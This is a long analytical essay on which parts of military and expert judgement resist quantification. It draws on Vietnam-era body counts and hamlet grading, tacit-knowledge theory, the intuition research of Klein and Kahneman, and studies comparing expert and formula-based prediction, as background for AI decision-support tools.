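# Which Parts of Expert Judgement Resist Quantification, and How AI Decision Tools Can Handle Qualitative Factors

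## What it means to put a judgement into numbers

Military and security decisions rest on a mixture of counts, estimates and opinions. A staff preparing an operation can count its own trucks and shells, but it can only estimate how many enemy soldiers hold a town, and it has to rely on somebody's opinion about whether they will fight. To quantify a factor is to assign numbers to it so that arithmetic on the numbers yields something true about the factor. Judgement is what people add when the recorded data do not settle a question of fact, likelihood or value. Since the 1960s armed forces have used computers to put more of that judgement into numbers, and many are now adding artificial intelligence to the software that helps commanders choose. People have long argued about whether expert judgement resists quantification, and both sides tend to lump together difficulties that have little in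 common.

### Body counts and hamlet grades

The United States ran into most of these difficulties during the Vietnam War. In the Second World War, its commanders could follow their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army tried to measure its effectiveness in Vietnam, contrasts Vietnam with the Normandy campaign. In Normandy, ground taken, troops ashore and Germans killed or captured were all usable indicators, because taking ground and killing the enemy both led towards victory. Vietnam had no clear front line, and insurgent units could resume their work once American troops had moved on. In February 1966, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, received several goals at a conference in Honolulu: to raise the share of the population living in secure areas, deny the insurgents more of their bases, and wear down enemy forces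 as fast as they could put men into the field.

The body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported, served the goal of attrition. Westmoreland's command hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could recruit, train and deploy them. Nobody could directly observe how close the enemy was to giving up, so the command counted the dead instead. A measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured directly is called a *proxy*, and it is only as good as the link between the two. The link was weak here. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) argues that the Americans vastly underestimated both how many casualties the enemy would accept and how far it could control its losses by declining to fight. A month with few enemy dead could therefore mean either that the enemy was beaten or that it was avoiding battle.

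The Americans used the Hamlet Evaluation System to try to grade something less definite, the "pacification" of the countryside. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked the CIA in October 1966 for a way to track it. According to *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017), the agency began work on a Monday and he approved its proposal that Friday. From January 1967, American advisers posted to South Vietnam's districts filled in a monthly worksheet for every hamlet they covered, more than 12,000 in all. The original worksheet had eighteen questions with up to five possible answers each, some about security (guerrilla incidents, local defences) and some about development (schools, clinics, public works). Grades ran from A, for a fully pacified hamlet, down to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Vietcong control. The system produced some 90,000 pages of data and reports every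 month. Yet Americans in Vietnam never agreed on what pacification was, as Young notes from Thomas Scoville's history of the programme. Some meant control of the population and others its allegiance; some had a short military operation in mind and others years of economic and political development. Lacking a definition is a worse problem than having a poor proxy for something defined, because nobody can check how well the proxy measures it.

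It is fairly clear that rewarding officers for the body count distorted it. Officers in Vietnam generally held a field command for six or twelve months, which was too short to build up a district's roads or its loyalty to the government. Askonas describes enemy dead as the one metric that a unit commander could reliably change in that time. Officers supplied the count themselves, and their superiors judged them by it. They went on unnecessary missions and counted the same dead twice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for hitting it. In Operation Speedy Express, the most notorious case, the 9th Division claimed 10,899 dead and recovered 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. Survivors can carry weapons away, so the ratio alone does not establish how many of the dead were fighters, but it is hard to explain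 as the result of ordinary battles. The division's commander was later promoted and given a higher command.

The hamlet grades seem to have escaped the worst of this, at least early on. In 1967 the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a private research firm, to test the system in the field. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) interviewed the advisers of forty districts, promising them anonymity. Only one said he took any account of how his superior would receive his grades. The superiors denied that they judged an adviser by whether his hamlets rose or fell. People do not always admit to such things, but the monthly grades also showed little sign of a steady rise, although Pool and colleagues could not rule out that advisers were leaving some deterioration unreported. They advised the Army to keep it that way by rewarding candid, accurate reporting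 over progress. Advisers were still more optimistic than hamlet chiefs or the study's own analysts about development, but not about security. Ambition is a poor explanation for this difference, since an ambitious officer would have inflated both grades.

Daddis calls the belief that the Army simply used body counts in Vietnam an "inaccurate simplification", and *A Problem of Metrics* (2009) argues that the sheer volume of other reports from the period contradicts it. Askonas, who draws most of his details from Daddis's book and so is not an independent source, says the command took in more than 180 metrics. Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's 2017 documentary series on the war told roughly the more familiar story, in which the Army counted bodies because it had no other idea, and the counts were lies. Estimates of the counts' accuracy differ. Askonas thinks the headquarters totals were off by no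 more than 15 or 20 per cent, because artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the claimed dead and those deaths were assessed more conservatively than the ones infantry patrols claimed. Scripps News' *Body Counts Didn't Mean Success In Vietnam, Won't With ISIS* reports that Pentagon officials later admitted the wartime total of over 950,000 was too high by as much as a third.

The size of that error matters less here than one might expect, because even with an honest count, Westmoreland still would not have known how many losses Hanoi could stand. The other metrics did not fill that gap. As Daddis wrote for History News Network, there were so many statistics to choose from that any commentator could find support for any prognosis.

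### Recording, encoding and measuring

"Putting it into numbers" can refer to three different acts. To *record* a factor is to write it down, in a notebook or a log. To *encode* it is to give it a form that a model can process, such as a number, a category, a rule or, with current software, a passage of text. A recorded input that a model can use is a *feature*. To *measure* the factor also requires that differences between the numbers match differences in the world. Each act can fail while the others succeed, as the hamlet worksheets show.

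Classrooms are easy to count, but some advisers complained that the education question credited only government-sponsored schools, even though strong private school systems operated throughout the country. An adviser could visit a full church school and have nowhere on the worksheet to record it. The school could have been counted, but the worksheet's designers had left it out.

Misconduct by friendly troops shows the opposite failure. Advisers graded it every month and the grades went into the computer, but no one could show that they measured anything. To test such grades, the Simulmatics team sent Vietnamese students to interview 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets, turned the answers into letter grades using the system's own criteria, and correlated them with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly,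 and 0 would mean that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. For misconduct, the correlation was very slightly below zero, whether the advisers' grades were compared with those from villagers, hamlet chiefs or the study's analysts.

The broader results from Pool and colleagues are less bleak, and uneven in an instructive way:

| Correlation of advisers' grades with those derived from | Security | Development | All factors |
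|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | .53 | .30 | .35 |
| Analysts' reading of the interviews | .53 | .14 | .23 |
| Villagers' answers | not available | not available | .07 |

Advisers' and villagers' ratings were within one letter of each other in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, but chance would have produced 66.8 per cent. Agreement was better than most on things that could be counted. For example, advisers' ratings of the share of refugees in a hamlet had a correlation of .53 with the chiefs' ratings. Pool and colleagues attribute this to the ease of counting heads and classrooms. That cannot be the whole explanation, because advisers also disagreed almost completely with everybody else about the condition of the main road out of the hamlet, which anyone can inspect.

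It also mattered who did the grading. Fourteen of the sixteen advisers with some training in Vietnamese agreed with the analysts to within one letter on their district's average, compared with six of the twelve without it. The numbers are small, but they illustrate that a letter in a database still records a person's judgement, good or bad.

All these figures measure *reliability*, meaning whether different observers agree. The study distinguishes this from *validity*, meaning whether they are right, which it could not test because it had no independent standard of pacification. Where adviser and villager differed, the adviser may have been better informed. The interviewers also had to stay out of the most dangerous hamlets, those graded E or under Vietcong control, so the test omits the places where a mistaken grade would have done the most harm.

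Then there is the arithmetic. Letter grades form an *ordinal scale*: they give an order but not the size of the gaps. The study coded A as 5, B as 4 and so on down to E as 1, and took averages. If two villagers' answers earned a D, one a C and two a B, the hamlet's grade was the average, 3, a C. That looks innocent. But suppose that the step from D to C is really twice as large as the step from C to B, so that D ought to count as 1. The same five answers now average 2.6, and the hamlet has slipped below C although nobody has changed their mind. The middle answer is a C under either coding. Rankings, middle values and counts of how many hamlets got each grade are safe on an ordinal scale, while averages and differences mean something only if there is reason to think the steps equal, a condition that formal methods for encoding judgement have to meet or work around. (The correlations in the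 table rest on the same averages, so they deserve some of the same caution.)

The way people apply a scale can also change over time. The command revised the worksheet in May 1967. In the months before, between 30 and 70 per cent of the sampled districts had changed some of their grades in any given month. In June the figure was between 68 and 91 per cent, and afterwards it fell back in most of the country. Events in the countryside are unlikely to explain the jump, and Pool and colleagues suspected the revision. They sensibly proposed that advisers use an asterisk to mark any grade they changed only because they had come to see the hamlet differently, and not because something new had happened there. Without some such device, a trend line mixes changes in the hamlets with changes in the advisers and the form. The National Archives' *HES70 Technical Documentation* lists three versions of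 the system between 1967 and 1974, so anyone who draws a trend line across the whole war faces this problem at least twice.

The body count and the hamlet grade therefore had different flaws. Body counts can be added and compared as ratios, but they were a doubtful proxy for progress. The hamlet grade was closer to what the command wanted to know, but turning its letters into averages lacked support. More careful counting would not have fixed either problem.

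### One assessment, taken apart

Suppose a brigade staff has to advise its commander whether to attack a garrison holding a small town. The staff's assessment lists about 600 defenders with ammunition for five days and grades their training as "medium". About 4,000 civilians are still in the town. The intelligence officer, who has followed this enemy commander for a year, writes in the remarks that she thinks the garrison is bluffing and will pull out if pressed.

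The troops and the ammunition are *counted* inputs. Both have a unit and a true zero, so the staff can do valid arithmetic even with an uncertain figure such as "500 to 700". These inputs still involve some judgement. "Five days" assumes a rate of fire that somebody chose, and if the commander wants to know the garrison's fighting strength, the headcount is a proxy for it.

Training is *gradable*. The staff can say with some confidence that this garrison is better trained than the nearby militia and worse trained than the enemy's guards regiment, but not by how much. They could instead count something, such as hours on the firing range, but that would again be a proxy. If an army graded its own battalions by range hours, they would soon log more hours, whether or not their training improved.

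The officer has *sensed* a bluff and recorded it in a written remark. She can also encode it by saying she is 70 per cent sure. It is harder to establish whether the 70 measures anything. One could check whether, across many past estimates, the things she called 70 per cent likely happened about seven times in ten, a match that forecasters call *calibration*. But her commander will see only one outcome for this garrison, and he cannot judge from it whether 70 was the right number. The feeling itself is not necessarily reliable either. She may be responding to real signs that she cannot name, or she may be hoping for another bluff after being right about one last spring.

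Staffs can easily confuse two questions about the civilians. The first is how many of them the attack would kill or injure, a factual question that is hard to answer, though staffs can estimate the number and correct it later. The second is how much harm is *acceptable*, which is a value judgement. The law of war addresses it through proportionality, which bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. A commander can write down a limit, but that number records a decision, so better sensors or more data could not show it to be inaccurate as they might with "600 defenders".

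### Why a factor may resist

Someone who says that a factor in such an assessment cannot be quantified may mean any of five things. The factor may be *unrecorded*, as when the brigade's interpreter has noticed that the garrison's officers have sent their families away, but no log has a field for that. It may be *unstatable*, if the intelligence officer really is picking up on something in the enemy's behaviour but cannot say what. It may be *unanticipated*, as when the two companies in the garrison have fallen out over pay and whoever drew up the list of factors never thought of such a thing. It may be *unrepeated*, since this garrison under this commander will face this attack only once, and there is no series of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. Or it may be *evaluative*, as with how much harm is acceptable.

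These five call for quite different responses. A missing record takes money and attention to fix, but someone can usually start keeping one right away. An expert who cannot state what she knows might still reveal it in a good interview or through her pattern of choices. Listing more possibilities helps with surprises only up to a point, because the next surprise will not be on the longer list. Recording more data cannot turn the question of what a commander ought to accept into a question of fact. An argument that works for one of the five can therefore fail completely for another. Showing that machines now pick up cues that experts could never articulate does not establish anything about values, and the fact that values are not measurements is no reason to doubt a forecast of when the ammunition will run out.

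Factors in real judgements are often hard to quantify for several reasons at once. The suspected bluff, for example, is hard to put into words and will not happen again, and the suspicion may rest partly on information that nobody wrote down.

### What a decision tool does with all this

A *decision tool* is software that informs, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. The military literature calls it a decision support system. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), such systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees that specialists built and extended by hand. Developers increasingly train them on large datasets, from which the software extracts patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. In a headquarters, the tools process raw intelligence and assemble an operational picture from scattered sources. They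 can also generate and rank courses of action. Palantir, an American software company, says that its MetaConstellation platform combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and answers questions in plain English. Vendors also advertise language models, which are trained on text and can read and produce prose, for drafting briefings.

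For the attack on the garrison, such a tool might take the 600 defenders, the five days of ammunition and the training grade as features and rank "encircle and wait" above "attack at dawn". The officer's remark affects that ranking only if somebody has encoded it, as a probability or as text, and the builders have given the software a way to weigh it against the other inputs. Otherwise it can affect the decision only through a commander who reads the remarks, or knows the officer, and overrides the recommendation.

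## Tacit knowledge and whether it can be written down

The intelligence officer who senses a bluff but can't say what gives it away may have *tacit knowledge*, which is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not stated or cannot state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher. Many people who doubt that computers can replace experts have relied on his claim, which is sounder than the conclusion they draw from it.

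### What Polanyi claimed

Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and his plainest example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist can ride with no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Similarly, we can pick out an acquaintance among a million people but usually can't say how. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even then the picture was only one clue among others. Polanyi also mentions Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only from a film of him walking.

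Polanyi explains such cases by two kinds of awareness. We attend to a whole, such as a face, while relying on parts that we do not attend to. Switching attention to the parts can wreck the performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about his fingers. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) also describes laboratory support for this view. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, yet could not identify those syllables when asked. Eriksen, another psychologist, disputed the finding for several years before accepting it in 1960.

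So people do have knowledge that they cannot report. It is less clear that nobody else can report it for them. Polanyi himself gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle: steer towards the side on which you are falling, along a curve whose radius *r* depends on your speed *v* and your angle of imbalance *α*:

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

In Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle, the curve should be four times as wide at twice the speed, and half as wide at twice the angle of imbalance. Polanyi is surely right that nobody learns to cycle by memorising this, but an engineer could build the formula into a machine with a tilt sensor and a steering motor. He also accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill after the event. Someone with better instruments may therefore be able to describe what a particular person cannot explain at a particular time.

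Polanyi also made a much broader claim, that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because a person always needs some unstated understanding to apply a stated rule. A learner driver can know the manual by heart and still have to find out what its words refer to in the car. That may well be true, but it applies to counting trucks as much as to sensing a bluff, so it doesn't help a staff tell which factors will resist a model. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to see one common pattern in all the problems he applied his theory to.

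### Three ways of being tacit

Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies how scientists work, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. He insists on this division in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words with enough effort but haven't, because of how they deal with each other. The holder may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener needs to hear. Collins studied a case in which scientists in Western laboratories struggled to reproduce a Moscow group's measurements on sapphire crystals and grew suspicious of the Russian results. Trust returned only when scientists from both sides did the measurements together. Much of the knowledge that the last section called unrecorded is relational.

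*Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Teaching it may take long personal contact, but Collins thinks we can infer little about the knowledge itself from this, and that scientists could in principle explain it and machines might share it.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Standard examples are the rules of a language and the habits a cyclist needs in city traffic, such as knowing what a driver's glance means in that city. According to Taber's (2013) review, *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins locates this knowledge in the society itself, comparing its connected brains to the neurones in one brain and the individual to a parasite living off the result. This is the only kind of tacit knowledge that Collins sees no way of making explicit.

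When an expert doesn't explain a judgement, that alone doesn't show which kind of tacit knowledge is involved. The officer who suspects a bluff may know a fact about the enemy commander that nobody has asked her for. Her brain may instead have picked up a rhythm in his radio traffic, or she may have absorbed, from long contact with people of his background, how an officer in his position is expected to talk before a retreat. A good question would be enough to bring out the fact about the commander, but the other two kinds of knowledge would take more.

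### Deciding by recognition

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list their options. The researchers expected each commander to compare only two, but most came up with just one. In Klein's *recognition-primed decision* model, the commander recognises the fire as a familiar type, which brings a plausible action to mind. He imagines carrying it out. If it seems to work, he goes ahead, and if it has a flaw, he tries to modify it. If he can't easily fix it, he turns to the next most plausible action. He never scores options side by side, so he has no existing scores to enter into a decision tool that requires them.

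The skill lies mostly in recognising patterns. Researchers estimate that chess masters can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 on sight. The fireground commanders Klein studied had spent more than a decade learning their own.

Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of intuition, assessed candidates for officer training while serving in the Israeli army. After each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of certainty remained just as strong. When he and Klein later set out to map their disagreement about intuition, they found that they had little. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), their joint paper, adopts the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the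 expert access to something stored in memory.

If that is right, an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict what happens next, and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. In poker, good bets reliably improve a player's chances even though he loses many hands. Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. One early twentieth-century physician seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected the people he had picked out.

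An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because a correct intuition feels the same as a false one. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

### A bomb, a forecast and a campaign

Kahneman and Klein do not discuss bomb disposal, but their conditions are easy to apply to it. Explosives and circuits obey physics, and a bomb-maker tends to reuse what has worked for him, so an officer has cues to learn. Field experience is only a limited way to learn them. When a device fails to go off, the officer does not find out which of his precautions he needed, and when one does go off, he may not survive to learn from it. Most of the useful feedback has to come from training devices and from colleagues who take captured bombs apart. If an officer has had plenty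 of both, his judgement that a familiar type of device looks wrong deserves some trust. That trust shouldn't extend to his guess about how a new type works, especially if its maker has watched disposal teams and designed it around their habits.

The intelligence analyst's case is more mixed. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists photo interpreters among the professions whose experienced members perform well, and intelligence analysts among those whose members perform badly. This fits the two conditions. An interpreter who identifies a shape as a missile launcher can often learn fairly soon whether it was one, while an analyst who predicts that a government will fall within five years waits a long time for an ambiguous answer. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasting as close to impossible for anyone. They use the term "fractionated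 expertise" for being skilled at some parts of a job and unskilled at others, which they think is the rule. Judging the suspected bluff falls somewhere between these two tasks. The officer will find out within days whether she was right, which helps, but she has watched this enemy commander for only a year. It would be worth asking her how many of his threats she has judged and how many she got right.

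I doubt that a theatre commander, who directs a whole campaign, can learn from experience as a poker player does, although Kahneman and Klein name both warfare and poker as highly valid and substantially uncertain. A poker player sees thousands of hands, whereas a general may direct one or two campaigns in a career. The results take months to appear and depend partly on luck and the enemy's mistakes. He may also see only a proxy for them, such as the body counts in Vietnam. Wargames provide more practice, but their feedback is only as good as the designers' assumptions about the enemy. The same commander may be very good at telling from a subordinate's voice that he is exhausted, a skill that everyone practises for years in ordinary life. His staff would do well to trust that judgement more than his sense of when the enemy government will sue for peace.

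### From "cannot say" to "cannot automate"

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name *Polanyi's paradox* to the gap between what people can do and what they can explain, which he saw as a major obstacle to automation. The argument that many people draw from it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts cannot state the rules they follow.
2. What cannot be stated cannot be programmed.
3. Therefore expertise cannot be automated.

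In 1966 Polanyi rejected the idea that a computer could reproduce mental processes, arguing that we recognise those processes largely by clues we cannot put into words. But he was concerned with whether a machine could think and feel, and he would have denied that it could "however perfectly it would reproduce the outward actions" of a mind. A brigade that wants to know whether a road is mined needs only the outward action, so his argument does not rule out automating that judgement.

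Many experts cannot state their rules when simply asked, but a good interview can draw out more of what they know. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, whose work Kahneman and Klein describe, studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but when the researchers took them through particular incidents in detail, they identified a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to develop a training course. The interviews may not have captured everything the nurses knew, but they show that an expert's inability to explain a judgement is weak evidence that nobody can find out how it was made. Language models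 may come to assist with this kind of interviewing.

Even if no interviewer can draw out some part of a skill, the argument still depends on its premise about programming, which was plausible when a person had to write out the rule. In machine learning, people instead supply examples, each labelled with the right answer. The program starts with more or less arbitrary numerical weights, guesses an example's label, compares the guess with the true label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, and nobody has to state the rule. Software now routinely recognises faces, Polanyi's favourite case. In 2016 the AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one, although strong players often cannot say why a move is good. The argument also fails if the trained weights count as a statement of the rule, even an unreadable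 one, because then the rule could be stated after all.

A machine can even learn from an expert's judgements without the expert explaining them. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's judgements from the test's eleven scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied because, unlike a tired person, a formula treats the same profile the same way every time. But the test had already reduced every patient to eleven numbers, so the equations could copy only how clinicians weighed those numbers, not any ability to notice cues the test left out. Separate tests would be needed to show whether experts do notice such cues. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*,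 also argues that similar actions can come from different reasoning, so a model that copies an expert's behaviour might stop matching the expert when the situation changes. The paper is conceptual, but the concern is reasonable.

### When there are few examples

All this depends on having the examples. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building a useful algorithm include a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Face recognition meets these requirements, but judgements about sieges mostly don't.

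Suppose an army has good records of twelve sieges, in each of which the garrison either held out or gave up. A yes-or-no cue that is unrelated to the outcome and present half the time has a 1 in 4,096 chance (one half to the twelfth power) of matching all twelve outcomes by luck. Anyone who searches through 5,000 such cues should therefore expect to find about one that fits every recorded siege but is useless for predicting the thirteenth. With forty sieges on record, each cue's chance of a perfect match falls to about one in a trillion.

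Some techniques help when labelled cases are scarce. Because Go has exact rules, a program can generate as many labelled games as it needs by playing itself, but no one has exact rules for how a frightened garrison behaves. Models already trained on huge collections of text or images can learn a new task from far fewer labelled cases, and the number they need keeps falling. Someone still has to check whether the model has learned the right thing, which is hard with only twelve sieges.

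A shortage of cases limits experts as well as algorithms. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting a person's intuition closely resemble the conditions for building an algorithm, because neither a person nor an algorithm can learn a pattern from cases that never occurred. If there are too few campaigns to automate a theatre commander's judgement, there are also too few to make the commander's intuition reliable. The conditions differ in one case, when an expert's experience goes unrecorded. A fireground commander may have seen hundreds of fires, with good feedback, while nobody recorded what he saw or heard. His intuition can be excellent even though a machine has nothing to learn from. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, claims that current AI systems handle explicit knowledge well but are poorly equipped for this kind of expert sensing, and proposes capturing experts' weak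 signals over long periods so that software can model them. Yuan doesn't test the claim about current systems, but the proposal does at least treat the obstacle as a lack of records.

### Knowledge that a community holds

Collins's idea of collective knowledge provides the best argument for the human expert, and it holds up better against the success of machine learning than the argument about rules that experts can't state. A face-recognition program can learn because whose face it was is a matter of fact. In matters of custom, the right answer depends on how a community behaves now, and the community can change it. Suppose the elders of the town send a gift of bread to the brigade outside. It could be a welcome, a routine courtesy or a plea to stay away. The meaning may have shifted last month, after another unit accepted the same gift and then searched the houses. A model trained on older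 cases would interpret the gift by the older custom, and adding more old cases would only increase its confidence in that reading. Collins calls this difficulty the socialisation problem. A person who lives in the town learns the current custom because the townspeople correct him, often without intending to teach him. The better performance of the language-trained advisers in Vietnam fits Collins's account, though there were few of them.

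The rules of language, the usual example of collective knowledge, are now an awkward one for Collins, because language models write fluent, idiomatic prose without having grown up in a society. Much of what a society knows evidently ends up in its texts. Collins also describes the individual as a parasite who draws on a society's knowledge without containing it. If a person can do this, it isn't obvious why a machine trained on the society's writing could not do some of the same.

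I think the reply still holds for communities that write little down, keep outsiders away or change quickly. This claim is narrower than saying machines can never have social knowledge, but it covers many militias and villages, often the ones a military staff most needs to understand. It also applies to the staff's own experts, since an officer who left the region five years ago is working from old cases too.

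### The personal element in intelligence analysis

Since the late twentieth century, many intelligence services have taught *structured analytic techniques*, which break a problem into explicit steps to limit bias. In one of them, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the analyst lists rival explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Some scholars now argue that it is a mistake to try to remove the analyst's personal contribution from analysis. Robinson makes this case in *Tacit Knowledge and Intelligence Analysis*, drawing on Polanyi and a 2021 article by Ormerod to argue that all knowledge has a "personal coefficient", a contribution from the knower's own experience and commitment.

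Robinson's case is most convincing about the start of the work. Before applying any technique, an analyst has to decide what the question means and which variables might matter. A checklist can't settle this, because someone had to choose what went on it. Putting the pieces back together afterwards takes a similar skill. Robinson compares the techniques to the instructions given to a new driver, which stand in for habits that an experienced driver no longer notices. He suggests that this is why analysts seldom use them. To guard against bias, he would still have analysts submit the finished analysis to structured techniques or to review by colleagues.

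The argument is weaker when it moves from "analysts cannot avoid personal judgement" to "personal judgement makes the analysis better", because Robinson doesn't compare forecasts made with and without it. Even if structured techniques have disappointed, that doesn't show unaided intuition would have done better, since both may fail on a question that nobody can answer. Deadlines would also explain why analysts skip the techniques. And intelligence analysts were on Shanteau's list of professions in which experience had not produced good performance. An analyst's judgement about a photograph of an airfield has probably been corrected over many years. Her judgement in a five-year forecast may feel the same to her, even though it hasn't had that correction.

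Robinson also cites Pili's observation that inexperienced analysts may struggle to judge a computer-generated assessment because they lack the tacit knowledge to see what is wrong with it. That could become a bigger problem as the tools improve. The tasks easiest to hand to software are the frequent ones with clear answers, which also give junior analysts the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

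## Testing whether experts use information that a model lacks

The intelligence officer's suspicion of a bluff deserves weight in the decision if it reflects something about the garrison that is missing from the staff's data. The obvious test is to compare experts' predictions with those of a formula that uses only the data. Researchers have made such comparisons since the 1920s, and the experts have usually done no better than the formula. But an expert can predict less accurately than the formula and still have information that it lacks, which a newer statistical test can detect.

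### Formulas against experts

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces comparisons of expert and formal prediction back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, such as the type of crime, age and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

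In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus an interviewer's notes, personality and interest inventories, other test scores and an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies. They also interviewed the student. Even with this extra information, they predicted grades about as well as the equation for women and less well for men.

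The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all of them, once one study that he had scored for the clinicians is corrected to a draw. The book prompted many new comparisons. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the accumulated studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same project counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the expert and 64 were practically equal. A study counted as a win for either side only if the difference was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. In most of the studies the expert had all the information that the formula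 used and more, and the formula never had information that the expert lacked. The eight studies that favoured the expert had no obvious feature in common, and the experts' experience made little or no difference.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found that statistical methods did better, though only "somewhat". How strong the case for formulas looks depends partly on how one counts ties. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count them in the formula's favour because it is generally cheaper. That is reasonable in a clinic that already has a formula, but a headquarters would first have to build one and collect the cases for it.

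Burgess's tally gave every fact the same weight. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that such formulas, which put cues on a common scale and add them up, can compete with carefully fitted equations. Suppose the best possible formula for two cues counts one twice as heavily as the other. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, their plain sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the best formula, so the two rank cases almost identically. Accuracy depends mostly on choosing the right cues and knowing which way each one points. Weights still matter somewhat. In the pooled studies, equations with fitted weights did best and plain sums of raw scores did less well, although raw scores are not on a common scale as Dawes's cues were. Equal weights are attractive to a staff with few past cases because they don't have to be estimated from data.

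A formula's inputs can also be subjective judgements. In 1941 the researcher Wittman built a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were fairly objective, such as the length of the illness, but others were highly interpretive judgements of character in the Freudian style. Wittman chose the weights by judgement, based on earlier studies. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission and 85 per cent of those who did not improve, compared with 52 and 49 per cent for the psychiatric staff. The staff also assessed the results of the treatment after making their predictions, which if anything should have biased the comparison in their favour. It seems that people can be good at noticing things about a case but bad at combining them. If so, the officer's remark about the bluff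 might be more useful as one input to a formula than as the basis of her own overall forecast.

### A worse forecaster who knows more

A contest of accuracy mixes up what a forecaster knows with how well she turns it into a prediction. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, separate the two with a small model:

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* is what the data record, *U* is something that only the expert can see, and *ε*₁ is luck. For a siege, *Y* might be how much longer than average a garrison holds out, *X* the state of its supplies and *U* the mood of its commander. An algorithm that learns from enough past cases will predict *X*, which is the best anyone can do without seeing *U*. The expert sees both but uses them crudely:

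$$\hat{Y} = \operatorname{sign}(X) + \operatorname{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2$$

She registers only whether each factor is favourable (+1) or unfavourable (−1), and *ε*₂ stands for her own inconsistency.

Alur and colleagues simulated this with *X* spread evenly between −2 and 2, *U* spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both kinds of noise with a variance of 1. The algorithm's average squared error was 1.33, and the expert's was twice that, at 2.67. The best possible linear rescaling of her predictions only reduced her error to 1.92. A manager who replaced her because of these figures would lose the information her prediction contains about the sign of *U*, which no algorithm can extract from *X*. Subtracting her crude reading of *X* from her prediction and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction lowers the expected error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

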